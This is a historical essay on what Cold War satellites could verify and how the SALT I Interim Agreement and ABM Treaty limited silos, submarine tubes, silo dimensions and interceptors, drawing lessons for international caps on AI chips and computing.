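# What satellites could verify and what the SALT agreements limited, with the implications for caps on AI computing

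## What satellites could see, and why inspection was ruled out

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), held between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1969 to 1979, produced the first agreed ceilings on the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. Those ceilings fell mostly on launchers: the silos, submarine tubes and vehicles from which missiles are fired. Analysts could count silos in satellite photographs but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, and at first the agreements did not limit warheads or most aspects of missile performance. Some people who think about international agreements on artificial intelligence argue that if the superpowers capped what each could count from outside, states may have to cap physical objects such as AI chips and data centres, and leave uncapped the amount of computation used to train a model, which is much harder to observe from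 outside the building. This argument depends on the claim that the limits of observation decided what SALT capped. That claim is open to dispute, because strategy and politics may have decided it, with satellites only making the result possible.

The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, together called SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted systems for shooting down incoming missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the numbers of certain offensive launchers. At Vladivostok in 1974, Brezhnev and Gerald Ford agreed on the outline of a successor with equal ceilings for both sides. Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter signed it as SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, but the Senate never approved it. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter asked the majority leader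 in January 1980 to delay the floor debate.

An ICBM is a land-based intercontinental ballistic missile; the SALT II text, as the Federation of American Scientists reproduces it, sets the threshold at a range of 5,500 kilometres. An SLBM is a submarine-launched ballistic missile. MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) are warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target. Throw-weight is the useful weight a missile can deliver, which limits the number and size of its warheads. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The computation used to train a model is measured in total FLOP, and FLOP/s is the rate at which chips can perform these operations. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, performs very many of them in parallel. A data centre is a building that houses such chips, often many thousands of them, and supplies them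 with power and cooling.

### What the cameras and antennas showed

American monitoring relied mainly on satellite photography. CORONA, which flew its first successful mission in August 1960, exposed film and dropped it back to Earth in a capsule. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* reports that an early CORONA stayed in orbit for about a day, and interpreters in Washington could then wait several more days for the film. CORONA's pictures showed buildings, submarines, aircraft and tanks across huge stretches of Soviet territory, but without much technical detail. GAMBIT, which first flew in 1963, photographed a small number of targets about as sharply as the U-2 spy plane had, well enough for analysts to estimate a missile's range or a bomber's load. HEXAGON, first launched in June 1971, combined GAMBIT's detail with CORONA's broad coverage.

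Photographs reveal little about how a missile flies, so the United States also intercepted telemetry, the data a missile radios to its engineers on the ground during a test flight. It did this from ground stations around the Soviet periphery, ships, aircraft and, from June 1970, a satellite called RHYOLITE. Fuel-flow readings were one way to work out range, launch-weight and throw-weight, according to the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University wrote as testimony for a mock Senate hearing on the treaty.

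Radars and infrared sensors near the impact area could detect that a test missile had released several warheads, but even combined with them, satellites could not establish what a given missile in its silo carried. The RAND analyst Robert Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, rated the ability to tell a MIRVed missile from a similar single-warhead one as "nonexistent". A missile's outside dimensions also revealed little about its accuracy or how well its silo would survive an attack.

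Within those limits, analysts were highly confident in their estimates. A 1968 intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complex in the past year. Absence is hard to prove, but analysts believed that CORONA would have photographed any such complex, according to a CIA history quoted by The Space Review. Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, said in 1972 that confidence in such estimates had allowed Nixon to enter the talks.

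The people who ran the satellites were less comfortable. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), whose existence was secret, followed the negotiations through liaison officers. One of its staff noted that its representative needed to "temper the optimism" about what its systems could do, and another complained that "other agencies have been speaking for the NRO". In October 1969 Captain John Meceda reported that the American verification group wanted to control throw-weight, with no indication of how anyone would check it. In later memoranda, NRO officers worried about multiple warheads and about missile interceptors disguised as anti-aircraft weapons. These specific doubts do not contradict the 1968 report, because none of them was about losing count of silos.

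The talks also influenced the satellite program. In spring 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON to save money. Roland Inlow, a CIA official who had worked on preparations for SALT, then wrote a series of papers pointing out that the American proposals all assumed the wide-area photography HEXAGON would provide. The White House restored HEXAGON and cancelled a different satellite instead. American negotiators were designing limits around a camera that would not fly for another two years. In July 1969 the administration also created a Verification Panel to judge whether the United States could monitor Soviet activity under any given agreement. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documentary volume on the talks records that the panel became the main forum for every technical aspect of SALT. This is decent evidence that the ability to monitor compliance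 shaped the American position from the start, though it doesn't establish that this ability was the reason for making the proposals.

### The inspection impasse, 1946–1970

On-site inspection, in which one party sends people into the other's facilities to check compliance, is the obvious remedy for what satellites cannot see. According to Perry, the United States insisted on some form of it in every discussion of arms limitation from 1946 to 1970. The Soviet Union usually replied that inspection before general and complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage. The same deadlock occurred in talks on nuclear testing, troops in Europe and weapons in space.

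Soviet objections to inspection were selective. Perry notes that Moscow had no objection in principle to inspections of other states' territories. Its attitude to satellites also shifted. In 1960 a Soviet writer on international law called the use of satellites for intelligence unlawful, but in July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors in verifying a test ban. The Soviet Union also had less to gain from inspection than the United States did. Perry quotes the journalist John Newhouse's observation that the United States concealed little of what it did, so inspectors there would have told Moscow little it could not learn otherwise.

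By 1965 some American officials had concluded that the United States could verify limits on missile launchers without on-site inspection in the Soviet Union. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, suggested publicly that the United States could avoid the inspection problem by relying on "our own unilateral capability". After July 1968 the government was privately ready to accept an agreement verified that way, but it officially continued to demand inspection until 1970, when the Soviet Union refused to discuss it further.

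Perry finds it interesting that the final Soviet refusal came so soon after the private American decision, but he does not claim that one caused the other. Still, Warnke had said it aloud, and a Soviet negotiator who suspected that the Americans would settle for satellites had no reason to offer more. If so, satellites filled the gap left by the refusal of inspection and also made it easier for the Soviets to refuse.

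### Three clauses and an exemption

The SALT agreements relied on "national technical means of verification" (NTM) instead of inspection. NTM are a state's own monitoring systems, chiefly satellites and signal-collecting stations, which it uses to check a treaty without entering the other party's territory. Perry traces the wording to the test-ban diplomacy of 1961–1963 and credits the Soviets with the usefully vague word "technical"; other accounts find the full phrase first in SALT. The State Department's account in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* mentions intensive research into verifying possible agreements without access to the other side's territory. The resulting provisions are in Article XII of the ABM Treaty and, with only the name of the agreement changed, in Article V of the Interim Agreement.

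Article V, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, provides that each party shall use the NTM at its disposal "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Each party agrees not to interfere with the other's NTM when they are used in that manner, and not to use deliberate concealment measures that impede verification by NTM. The duty not to conceal "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

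The treaties protect only lawful monitoring from interference, and they never define which monitoring is lawful. In 1970 the Soviets made clear that they would distinguish national means from espionage. Their only example of espionage was the U-2 programme, and the Americans never established whether the Soviets objected to the flights through their airspace or to the sharpness of the pictures. Perry writes that the American delegation did not inquire too closely. Washington drafted an interpretive statement saying that current ways of operating national technical means could continue, and Soviet negotiators at first agreed not to respond to it. On 2 February 1972 they changed their minds and said they would reply that Article XII was adequate as it stood. American agencies then disagreed over whether to make a statement at all. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement, while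 the State Department and the CIA preferred none.

The exemption originated with the Soviets. By the end of the 1970 Helsinki round, informal exchanges had produced an implied understanding against any concealment that departed from established building practices. On a plain reading, this allowed existing practices to continue, so a shed that had always covered a shipyard could stay, but a new roof over a silo field would raise a question. It also favored whichever side had been more secretive before 1972. By 1977, Perry reports, Americans believed the Soviets were taking unfair advantage of what he calls the "grandfather clause".

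Secrecy also caused trouble on the American side. The government did not openly acknowledge its reconnaissance satellites, but Congress and the public needed confidence in them to trust the treaty. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite solely for verification, partly so that the United States would have evidence it could show when it accused the Soviets of cheating. The administration turned him down. To stop a violation, the United States would still have to disclose that it knew about it, which might reveal how it had found out.

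### How much verification was enough

Defenders of SALT held NTM to a standard of adequate verification, which meant detecting militarily significant cheating in time to respond, not detecting every violation. In the Mershon Center paper, Milburn and Watman define it as the level that makes the chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation. In response to alarm over the loss of American listening posts in Iran, they argue that verification is less demanding than military intelligence in general, because only the characteristics a treaty limits are relevant to it.

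They also calculate the chance that a covert programme would escape detection. A new strategic weapon has to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment, which takes at least ten years or so, and the United States could watch every stage except research. If it had only an even chance of catching the programme at each of the other four stages, the chance of missing it at all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. That figure is reassuring, but it assumes that the stages are independent, and they probably are not. A government that has found a way to hide its tests may well have found a way to hide its factories. If hiding one stage guaranteed hiding the others, the chance of escape would be 50 per cent.

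Perry is more sceptical, for reasons that do not depend on the odds of detection. Detection may come late, and a state caught with a weapon largely developed and partly deployed might be about as well off as one that finished in secret. Photographs may also be ambiguous, which would make it hard for an American president to start a costly build-up in response. Perry argues that states are deterred from cheating by their *belief* that the other side can see, which works as long as nobody has cause to doubt it. He also doubted that Congress would tolerate the uncertainties that technical experts accepted. The level of verification that counted as adequate therefore depended partly on what the Senate would accept, and it could change even if the satellites did not.

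### The trade-off between transparency and security

Perry's history covers when the two governments gave up on inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) give a general reason why the governments might have had to. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states fail to limit arms, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns things that would help in attacking it. A workable deal therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side gains more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal.

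Their model has one state that may arm and another that monitors it. Each attempt at arming costs the first state *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If an attempt fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. Write *S* for what the two sides together save by having a deal, *G* for what the arming state gains if it succeeds (compared with what it gets once caught), and δ for the discount on future payoffs. A "closed" deal, one without inspectors, is possible if and only if

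$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the value of the deal multiplied by the probability that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds and becomes obvious or because it fails and the monitor notices.

The model puts the idea of adequate verification into algebra, and the monitoring it requires depends heavily on how likely each attempt to arm is to succeed. As an invented example, suppose the deal saves 10, successful arming is worth 40, each attempt costs 1, and there is no discounting. If an attempt has a 1-in-20 chance of succeeding in any period, the deal holds as long as the monitor catches about 5 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance is 1 in 5, the monitor has to catch about 63 per cent. A deal can therefore hold with poor monitoring if it covers weapons that take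 a long time to acquire. The model also implies that a cap of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a cap of zero, since a little cheating matters less.

Inspection raises τ, but in the model it can also raise what the monitoring state would win in a conflict. Openness then has a ceiling as well as a floor, and where the floor lies above the ceiling no deal with inspectors exists. What remains are closed deals over things that are large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, and failed to limit air forces, because a factory that made airliners could make bombers. (That second case is the uncomfortable one for AI, since chips have civilian uses everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, start from the premise that almost all technology is dual use to some degree.)

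Cold War documents support the claim that both sides saw the trade-off. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets. According to a 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the main Soviet worry was military, because access to Soviet territory might help American planners find targets. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted on its own territory, expecting to gain the moral high ground when the Soviets refused.

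Coe and Vaynman's main evidence on SALT is a comparison between 1964 and 1972. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic forces with extensive inspection, and nothing came of it. In 1972 the two sides signed a broadly similar agreement without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. The mere existence of satellites does not easily explain it, since by 1964 CORONA had been returning film for four years and GAMBIT was already flying, but satellite coverage and confidence in it grew over the next eight years. Coe and Vaynman also concede in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into numerical inferiority. By 1972 the Soviet Union had spent years building up its forces to escape that position. Because both conditions changed over the same period, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

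Other explanations start from what governments wanted. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) presents the ABM Treaty as a product of the Nixon administration's mixed aims of disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman replied to accounts of this kind in 2019 that a government seeking superiority should still want it at the lowest cost, so ambition alone cannot explain why agreements are so rare. That seems right, but it leaves open why a particular agreement limits one thing and not another. A wish to restrain the opponent where it is strongest could matter as much to that choice as what satellites can see. Vaynman now gives more weight to domestic politics. In her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to the New Books Network's summary, uncertainty from events such as leadership transitions can open the way to arms control.

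The observability account is more convincing as an explanation of what was limited. The 1964 proposals concerned missiles, while SALT I limited silos and submarines, and Coe and Vaynman connect this change directly to what satellites could reliably photograph. Soviet inferiority can explain why Moscow refused a freeze in 1964 and accepted one in 1972, but it does much less to explain why the 1972 freeze applied to silos rather than the missiles inside them.

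## The 1972 freeze on missile silos and submarine launch tubes

The Interim Agreement consists of eight articles, a Protocol with the submarine numbers, and statements that the delegations made alongside the text. Article I barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. Article II barred them from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for older ICBMs deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ones. Article III limited submarine launch tubes and modern missile submarines to those operational or under construction on the day of signing, plus any that replaced older launchers. Article IV allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles and launchers within these limits.

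The remaining articles concern monitoring and procedure. The two governments would take compliance questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body created by the ABM Treaty. The agreement entered into force on 3 October 1972 for five years, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice. Shortly before it expired in 1977, with no successor ready, each government announced that it would keep observing the freeze if the other did, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, an overview by NTI, an American nuclear-security organisation.

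### The ceilings

Article I contains no number, and neither government had to declare how many silos it had. The commonly quoted totals came from the American side. According to a commentary printed with the treaty text, the United States had 1,054 land-based ICBMs in service and none under construction, while the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including some under construction that it was allowed to finish. So in practice the Soviet baseline was an American intelligence estimate. A State Department memorandum records that Brezhnev later remarked, in a conversation that included Nixon's national security adviser Henry Kissinger, that the Americans had published the launcher figures and the Soviets had not.

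The submarine numbers are in the Protocol. Each side had a starting level and a higher ceiling, and it could add tubes above the starting level only by retiring an older launcher for each new one.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers in 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes before any trade-ins | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine tubes | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
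| Older launchers to retire to reach the tube ceiling | 54 | 210 |

(One chapter of a Pentagon history, *SALT II: The Quest for Stability*, puts the American ceiling at 744 tubes. The Protocol's figure is 710.)

Because the exchange was one for one, trading in old ICBM launchers moved missiles from land to sea without adding any. The American total stayed at 1,710 launchers and the Soviet total at 2,358, about 38 per cent more. The Pentagon history explains the gap as compensation for American advantages in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy, none of which the agreement limited. The freeze also constrained the United States little in the short run, since it had no silos under construction and Nixon told Brezhnev that its next class of submarine would not enter service until 1979. Congress still disliked the unequal totals, and in September 1972 it passed a joint resolution urging the President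 to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

### Why analysts could count silos and tubes

A silo is a deep, reinforced shaft with a heavy lid, and digging one means moving a lot of earth over many months. Because silos stay in place, analysts had to find each one only once and could then concentrate on looking for new digging. Article I made this easier than an ordinary numerical ceiling would have because, as the commentary points out, a ban on starting new launchers also bars a side from relocating old ones. Any new hole was a possible violation, so analysts did not have to check whether it matched a closed hole in another missile field.

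Each side needed some launchers for testing and training, and could have dug operational silos under that label. The delegations therefore issued an agreed statement that the number of such launchers would not rise significantly. They left out mobile ICBM launchers, over American objections that these would be hard to verify.

Analysts could count launch tubes by satellite without finding missile submarines at sea, where they are designed to stay hidden. A shipyard takes years to build each submarine, the finished boat comes out into open water for fitting out and trials, and it returns to port between patrols. The launch tubes sit under rows of hatches on the deck, and every boat of a given class has the same number of them, so analysts could multiply that number by the boats they counted at the yard and the pier.

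The submarine limit was hardest to verify before a submarine was launched. Article III covered submarines "under construction", but satellites could not photograph a hull inside a roofed building hall. Article V banned concealment but exempted existing construction practices, so the ban did not solve this problem. The American delegation was worried enough to make a separate statement on 20 May 1972 stressing the importance of Article V, particularly for the fitting out and berthing of submarines.

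### The argument over the submarine baseline

By 25 May, the day before the signing, the two sides had agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 62 missile submarines and 950 launch tubes, but not on how many tubes to count as its starting level. The Soviet Union would have to give up an older launcher for each tube above that level. Kissinger met that evening in the Kremlin with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* for the day records their argument.

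The Soviet Union said it had 48 modern submarines, which at 16 tubes each made 768 tubes. Kissinger replied that the Americans thought it had 41 to 43 and did not believe the figure of 48. This part of the dispute was about observation. Boats still inside building halls could plausibly account for the difference of five to seven, since neither side could settle the count with a photograph.

Most of the evening's discussion, however, was about submarines that both governments knew about. The Soviet Union had two older types that carried three missiles each, which the Americans called the H-class (nuclear-powered) and the G-class (diesel-powered). Kissinger offered a baseline of 740 tubes, which included about 100 missiles on these older boats. Smirnov said he took the G-class as a joke, and Gromyko called the old boats toys.

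The H-class question was settled almost by accident, when Kissinger asked whether the Soviet draft, which referred to missiles on nuclear submarines, included the H-class. Smirnov said it always had. That left the roughly 70 missiles on diesel submarines to resolve. Around midnight Kissinger proposed a compromise that would leave the old diesel boats out of the count but count any modern missiles the Soviet Union put on them towards the 950. The submarine provisions of the Protocol end with a sentence to this effect.

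The original American proposal allowed the Soviet Union 640 modern tubes (740 less 100 old ones) before it had to retire anything, and the final terms allowed 710. The compromise therefore reduced the number of older launchers it would have had to scrap to fill all 950 places with modern missiles from 310 to 240. Kissinger's memoirs, quoted in the editors' notes to the memorandum, also give 240, and add that the Soviets in fact kept their 30 H-class missiles and stopped at 920 modern ones.

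Observation made a ceiling on submarine launch tubes feasible, but politics determined the particular numbers. Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, explained the 950 figure as the 740 existing submarine missiles plus the old land-based SS-7 and SS-8 launchers that Washington wanted the Soviets to give up. When Smirnov began dividing 740 by the number of tubes per boat, Kissinger told him, "The arithmetic is not hard, the politics is hard." Kissinger repeatedly said the Senate would reject any agreement that let the Soviets build new submarines without retiring something. Senior American officials had cabled that they would rather delay the whole agreement than drop submarines from it.

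The submarines of America's allies were a similar case. In a unilateral statement, the Soviet delegation said it would accept up to 50 modern submarines with 800 tubes for the United States and its NATO allies together. The American share was 41 boats with 656 tubes, which left the allies nine boats with 144 tubes. The Soviet Union claimed the right to build more submarines if the allies did. The United States rejected the claim twice, but nobody suggested that allied submarines were hard to count.

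### Retiring the old launchers

A trade-in rule works only if the other side can see that the old launchers are being removed. The delegations tied the timing to the replacement submarine's sea trials, which took place in open water. The owner had to begin dismantling the old launchers when the trials began and finish in the shortest period the two sides could agree on. The delegations left the detailed procedures to the Standing Consultative Commission. These procedures took effect on 3 July 1974 and included rules on timing and on notifying the other side.

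The procedures were tested in 1976. By then the Soviet Union had put enough new submarines to sea that it was required to have dismantled 51 old launchers, and it was late with 41 of them. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes the episode using a State Department compliance report. American intelligence had noticed the shortfall, but the Soviets admitted it in the Commission before the Americans could raise it. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more missile submarines begin sea trials until they had finished. The State Department reported that they kept both promises. It also noted small procedural discrepancies at some sites, but said none of the old launchers could fire a missile or return to service quickly.

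The Heritage Foundation thought this too relaxed and suspected that the Soviets were testing how much they could get away with. It also cited intelligence sources who counted 64 Soviet missile submarines, two over the limit. The Carter administration answered that the extra boats did not count because they had not yet been through sea trials. Counting a boat once it is in the water would be more intuitive, but the treaty's drafters had chosen a definite event instead and were bound by that choice.

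The submarine limit counted launch tubes, whatever missiles they held. On 23 May Brezhnev complained to Nixon about press reports of ten new American submarines with 24 missiles each. Kissinger answered that under a continuing ceiling the United States would retire three Polaris boats for every two new ones, which is 48 tubes either way. The new missiles could have a longer range and carry more without changing the count.

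### How much bigger a silo could get

The Americans' main worry about Soviet ICBMs was their size. A missile with a large throw-weight could carry warheads big enough, or numerous enough, to destroy the silos of Minuteman, the principal American ICBM. The biggest Soviet missile in 1972 was the SS-9. The freeze left the Soviet Union with 313 launchers for heavy missiles, and Article II was meant to stop it converting its other ICBM launchers to hold them.

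The two sides never agreed on what a heavy missile was, but in an agreed statement they promised not to significantly increase the dimensions of ICBM silo launchers when modernizing their forces. Smith then stated that "significantly" meant more than 10–15 per cent, and Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet delegate, replied that this matched the Soviet understanding. A NATO (1973) planning paper called the limit on silo size the agreement's only important constraint on quality.

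The trouble is that a percentage of "dimensions" is ambiguous. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so with diameter *d* and depth *h* its volume is

$$V = \frac{\pi}{4}\,d^{2}h$$

Depth enters once and diameter enters squared, so the extra volume depends heavily on which dimension grows.

| Increase applied to | Extra volume at 10% | Extra volume at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 10% | 15% |
| Diameter only | 21% | 32% |
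| Both | 33% | 52% |

A silo could gain a tenth in volume on the strictest reading and half on the loosest. Paul Nitze, a member of the American negotiating team, insisted that the background to the talks made it clear that a silo could grow by up to 15 per cent in one dimension, or possibly by some combination of the two, but not by the full amount in both. The negotiators may well have had that in mind, but the statement that Smith read out does not contain it. According to another State Department memorandum, Brezhnev later gave an even stricter version, that the two sides could make improvements "without any increase in diameter", which would have limited the gain in volume to 15 per cent.

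### Large missiles and small holes

Under either reading, the rule governed the silo and not the missile. The leaders discussed this problem in Moscow on 23 May 1972. *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control* (Aftergood, 2010) quotes the transcript of an exchange in which Brezhnev said "very irritably" that "You cannot put large missiles into small holes." Kissinger answered that it was more complicated than that.

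Kissinger was right, and it briefly looked as though he would get a limit on missiles as well. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for another meeting that day records Nixon explaining that a critic in the Senate could otherwise claim that modernization would let the Soviets double the size of a missile. Nixon proposed addressing this in a unilateral American statement. Brezhnev disliked having one agreement in Moscow and another in Washington, and made a better offer, a mutual commitment not to significantly increase the size of either silos or missiles. They discussed allowing an increase of 10 or 15 per cent, and Brezhnev wanted to consult his colleagues about the exact figure.

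Brezhnev even spotted the loophole in the draft, which permitted "modernization and replacement". He asked why the word "replacement" was needed. If the agreement allowed replacement, he said, military men would ask to replace each missile with a more powerful one, and "the factories would work full blast". Nixon pointed out that the Soviets had proposed allowing replacement, Kissinger added that the wording dated from January 1971, and Brezhnev dropped the objection.

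At the end of the meeting, Brezhnev telephoned his colleagues but reached only one. He said that he and Nixon had agreed in principle, but that for now they should keep the existing text, "the one that deals with silos only". He promised an answer in the morning. The limit on missile volume was never added to the text. Two days later, after the Soviets had offered and withdrawn a version that allowed no increase in silo size, Kissinger told Gromyko that the Americans had not insisted on limiting volume and would accept the word "significantly" with a number attached.

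Soviet reluctance in the final days of the summit stopped Nixon and Kissinger from signing a limit on missile size, which they were willing to do. American analysts could estimate the size of a missile, and they had figures for the SS-11 and would soon have them for its replacement. This weakens the view that the 1972 text covers silos because satellites could see them and not the missiles inside, although a limit on silos did have the advantage that analysts could check any silo at any time.

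The Americans resorted to the unilateral statement that Brezhnev had wanted to avoid. On 26 May their delegation expressed regret that the Soviet side would not agree on a common definition of a heavy missile. It said the United States would treat any ICBM as heavy if it was significantly larger in volume than the largest light ICBM then operational on either side, and that it expected the Soviet side to give this "due account". The Soviet delegation had made clear that it did not agree.

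### The SS-19

The largest light ICBM in service in 1972 was the Soviet SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic metres. By early 1975 the United States had established that the Soviet Union was replacing it with the SS-19, which the Heritage Foundation puts at about 100 cubic metres, an increase of 45 per cent. The SS-19 was a heavy missile by the American definition, and the Soviets were putting it into silos for light ones.

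American intelligence did not find that the silos had grown by more than the permitted 10–15 per cent. Two things let the missile grow so much more than the rule seemed to allow. First, by the arithmetic above, a cylinder gains 45 per cent in volume if its diameter and depth each grow by about 13 per cent, which is within the loose reading of the rule though not within Nitze's. Second, a missile does not fill its silo, so a designer who can narrow the gap between the missile and the wall can fit a bigger missile into the same hole.

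Colin Gray, a defence analyst quoted in the Heritage study, described another way round the limit. In a cold launch, compressed gas pushes the missile out of the silo before its engine ignites, so the silo needs less room for exhaust. Gray reckoned that this could increase the usable diameter by up to half. If so, an unchanged silo could hold a missile with 2.25 times the cross-section. The SS-19 used a conventional hot launch and did not need this method. In Gray's view, these ways round the limit together meant that the agreement did not meaningfully restrain the size of light missiles, and that the SS-19 violated only a unilateral American understanding.

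The State Department agreed that there was no violation, but raised the SS-19 with the Soviets anyway to stress how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles mattered for the next treaty. By 1978 the draft of SALT II had a proper dividing line, based on launch-weight and throw-weight. The Soviets had complaints too. In the conversation with Kissinger about published figures, Brezhnev said the Americans had found a way to fit a bigger Minuteman into the same silo, "though with some violations".

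The limit failed even though satellites could measure silos well enough to show that the Soviets had kept to it. The Americans cared about payload, or throw-weight, and silo size was only a loose stand-in for it. James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, spent much of his time in office pressing for limits on throw-weight because he feared what the SS-19 and the still larger SS-18 could do to the Minuteman missiles. A defender of the 1972 rule could fairly reply that it kept the SS-18 out of the SS-11's silos, and that no rule on missile size was on offer.

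### The silos that were not launchers

In 1973 American surveillance showed that the Soviets were building about 150 new silos of an unfamiliar design in their missile fields. If these were launchers, they clearly breached Article I and would add about 9 per cent to the Soviet ICBM force. The Soviets said they were hardened launch-control posts, underground shelters for the crews and equipment that fire the missiles.

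The explanation was hard to check by satellite. According to the Heritage Foundation, the new structures were cylindrical, with doors designed to blow away and the kind of suspension equipment found in a launcher. The two governments discussed them in 1975 and 1976. In early 1977 the United States reviewed its intelligence and closed the matter on the basis that the Soviets were using the silos for launch control at the time.

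Even the Heritage Foundation found it implausible that the Soviets would have tried to install 150 illegal missiles, knowing that the Americans would notice. It was more concerned that the structures could easily be converted to another use later, and it asked whether the Soviets had dismantled the old control posts, which the State Department report did not address. The episode supports both sides of the argument about satellites. They found every excavation promptly, as the freeze required. But the important question was what the holes were for, and settling it took about four years and much discussion, when an inspector could presumably have done so in an afternoon.

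### Why bombers stayed out

Bombers were at least as easy to see as silos because they were large, had distinctive outlines, and spent most of their time parked on a few airfields. CORONA had been photographing Soviet aircraft since the early 1960s. Yet the Interim Agreement "ignored strategic bombers", according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, so either side could have built as many as it liked.

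The American lead in bombers helps to explain why the 1972 freeze left them out. When American officials prepared for SALT II late that year, they put the existing total of missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,200 for the United States and 2,500 for the Soviet Union. Subtracting the 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet missile launchers leaves about 490 American bombers and 140 Soviet ones. These figures are rough because the totals are rounded, but the American lead was clearly more than three to one. A freeze on bombers at existing levels would have preserved that lead, just as the freeze on missiles preserved a Soviet one.

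A dispute involving aircraft had also blocked the talks earlier. The Soviet Union wanted to count American forward-based systems, meaning the shorter-range aircraft and missiles stationed in and around Europe, along with submarine bases in Scotland and Spain. The Soviets considered any weapon that could reach their territory strategic, wherever it was based. The United States refused, partly because the issue affected its commitments to NATO. In May 1971 the two governments broke the impasse by settling for a partial limit on certain offensive weapons, and the Soviets agreed to leave out forward-based systems.

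This arrangement was fragile. When Kissinger tried to bring the old diesel submarines into the baseline on 25 May 1972, Gromyko warned that if they were going to include everything, "we would have to start speaking about bases and aircraft". Kissinger described the extra Soviet submarines as compensation for geography. In effect, the Soviets got extra submarine tubes to offset American advantages that the agreement did not mention.

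The limits of satellite observation may partly explain why the freeze left out forward-based fighters, because satellites could count aircraft but not tell which ones carried nuclear weapons. They do not explain why it left out heavy bombers, which were few and easy to recognise. Before the first session of SALT II in November 1972, American officials had agreed among themselves that the next treaty's ceiling must include heavy bombers. Satellites had not improved in the six months since the freeze was signed in Moscow, but the officials now wanted equal totals for both sides, which looked much better for the United States if bombers were counted.

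## The ABM Treaty's limits on sites, launchers and radar power

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on the same day as the freeze on launchers, but the treaty regulated how weapons work in more detail. A missile defence in 1972 had three main parts: interceptor missiles, the launchers that fired them, and radars that found incoming warheads and guided the interceptors towards them. The treaty limited all three, banned several designs and set a numerical limit on the power of certain radars. That limit is evidence against the claim that SALT restricted only the number of objects and not their performance.

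### Two permitted sites, later one

Article I of the ABM Treaty (1972) bars each side from defending its whole territory against missiles or building a base for such a defence. Article III allows two exceptions, one around the national capital and one around a field of ICBM silos.

| | Around the capital | Around an ICBM field |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the area | 150 km | 150 km |
| Launchers | 100 | 100 |
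| Interceptors at launch sites | 100 | 100 |
| ABM radars | any number, within six circles up to 3 km across | two large ones and 18 smaller ones |

A hundred interceptors could not have protected Moscow from a full attack. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers under the freeze, so even if every interceptor hit its target and every American missile carried a single warhead, about 94 percent of the warheads would have got through.

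Article III's ceiling on interceptors covers only those at launch sites, not those in warehouses, which satellites could not see. To stop a side from firing a stockpile through its hundred launchers, Article V bans launchers that can fire more than one interceptor at a time and systems for reloading launchers rapidly. A separate agreed statement bans interceptors that carry more than one independently guided warhead. The Interim Agreement had no such rules for offensive missiles, so its launcher count was a much weaker measure of firepower.

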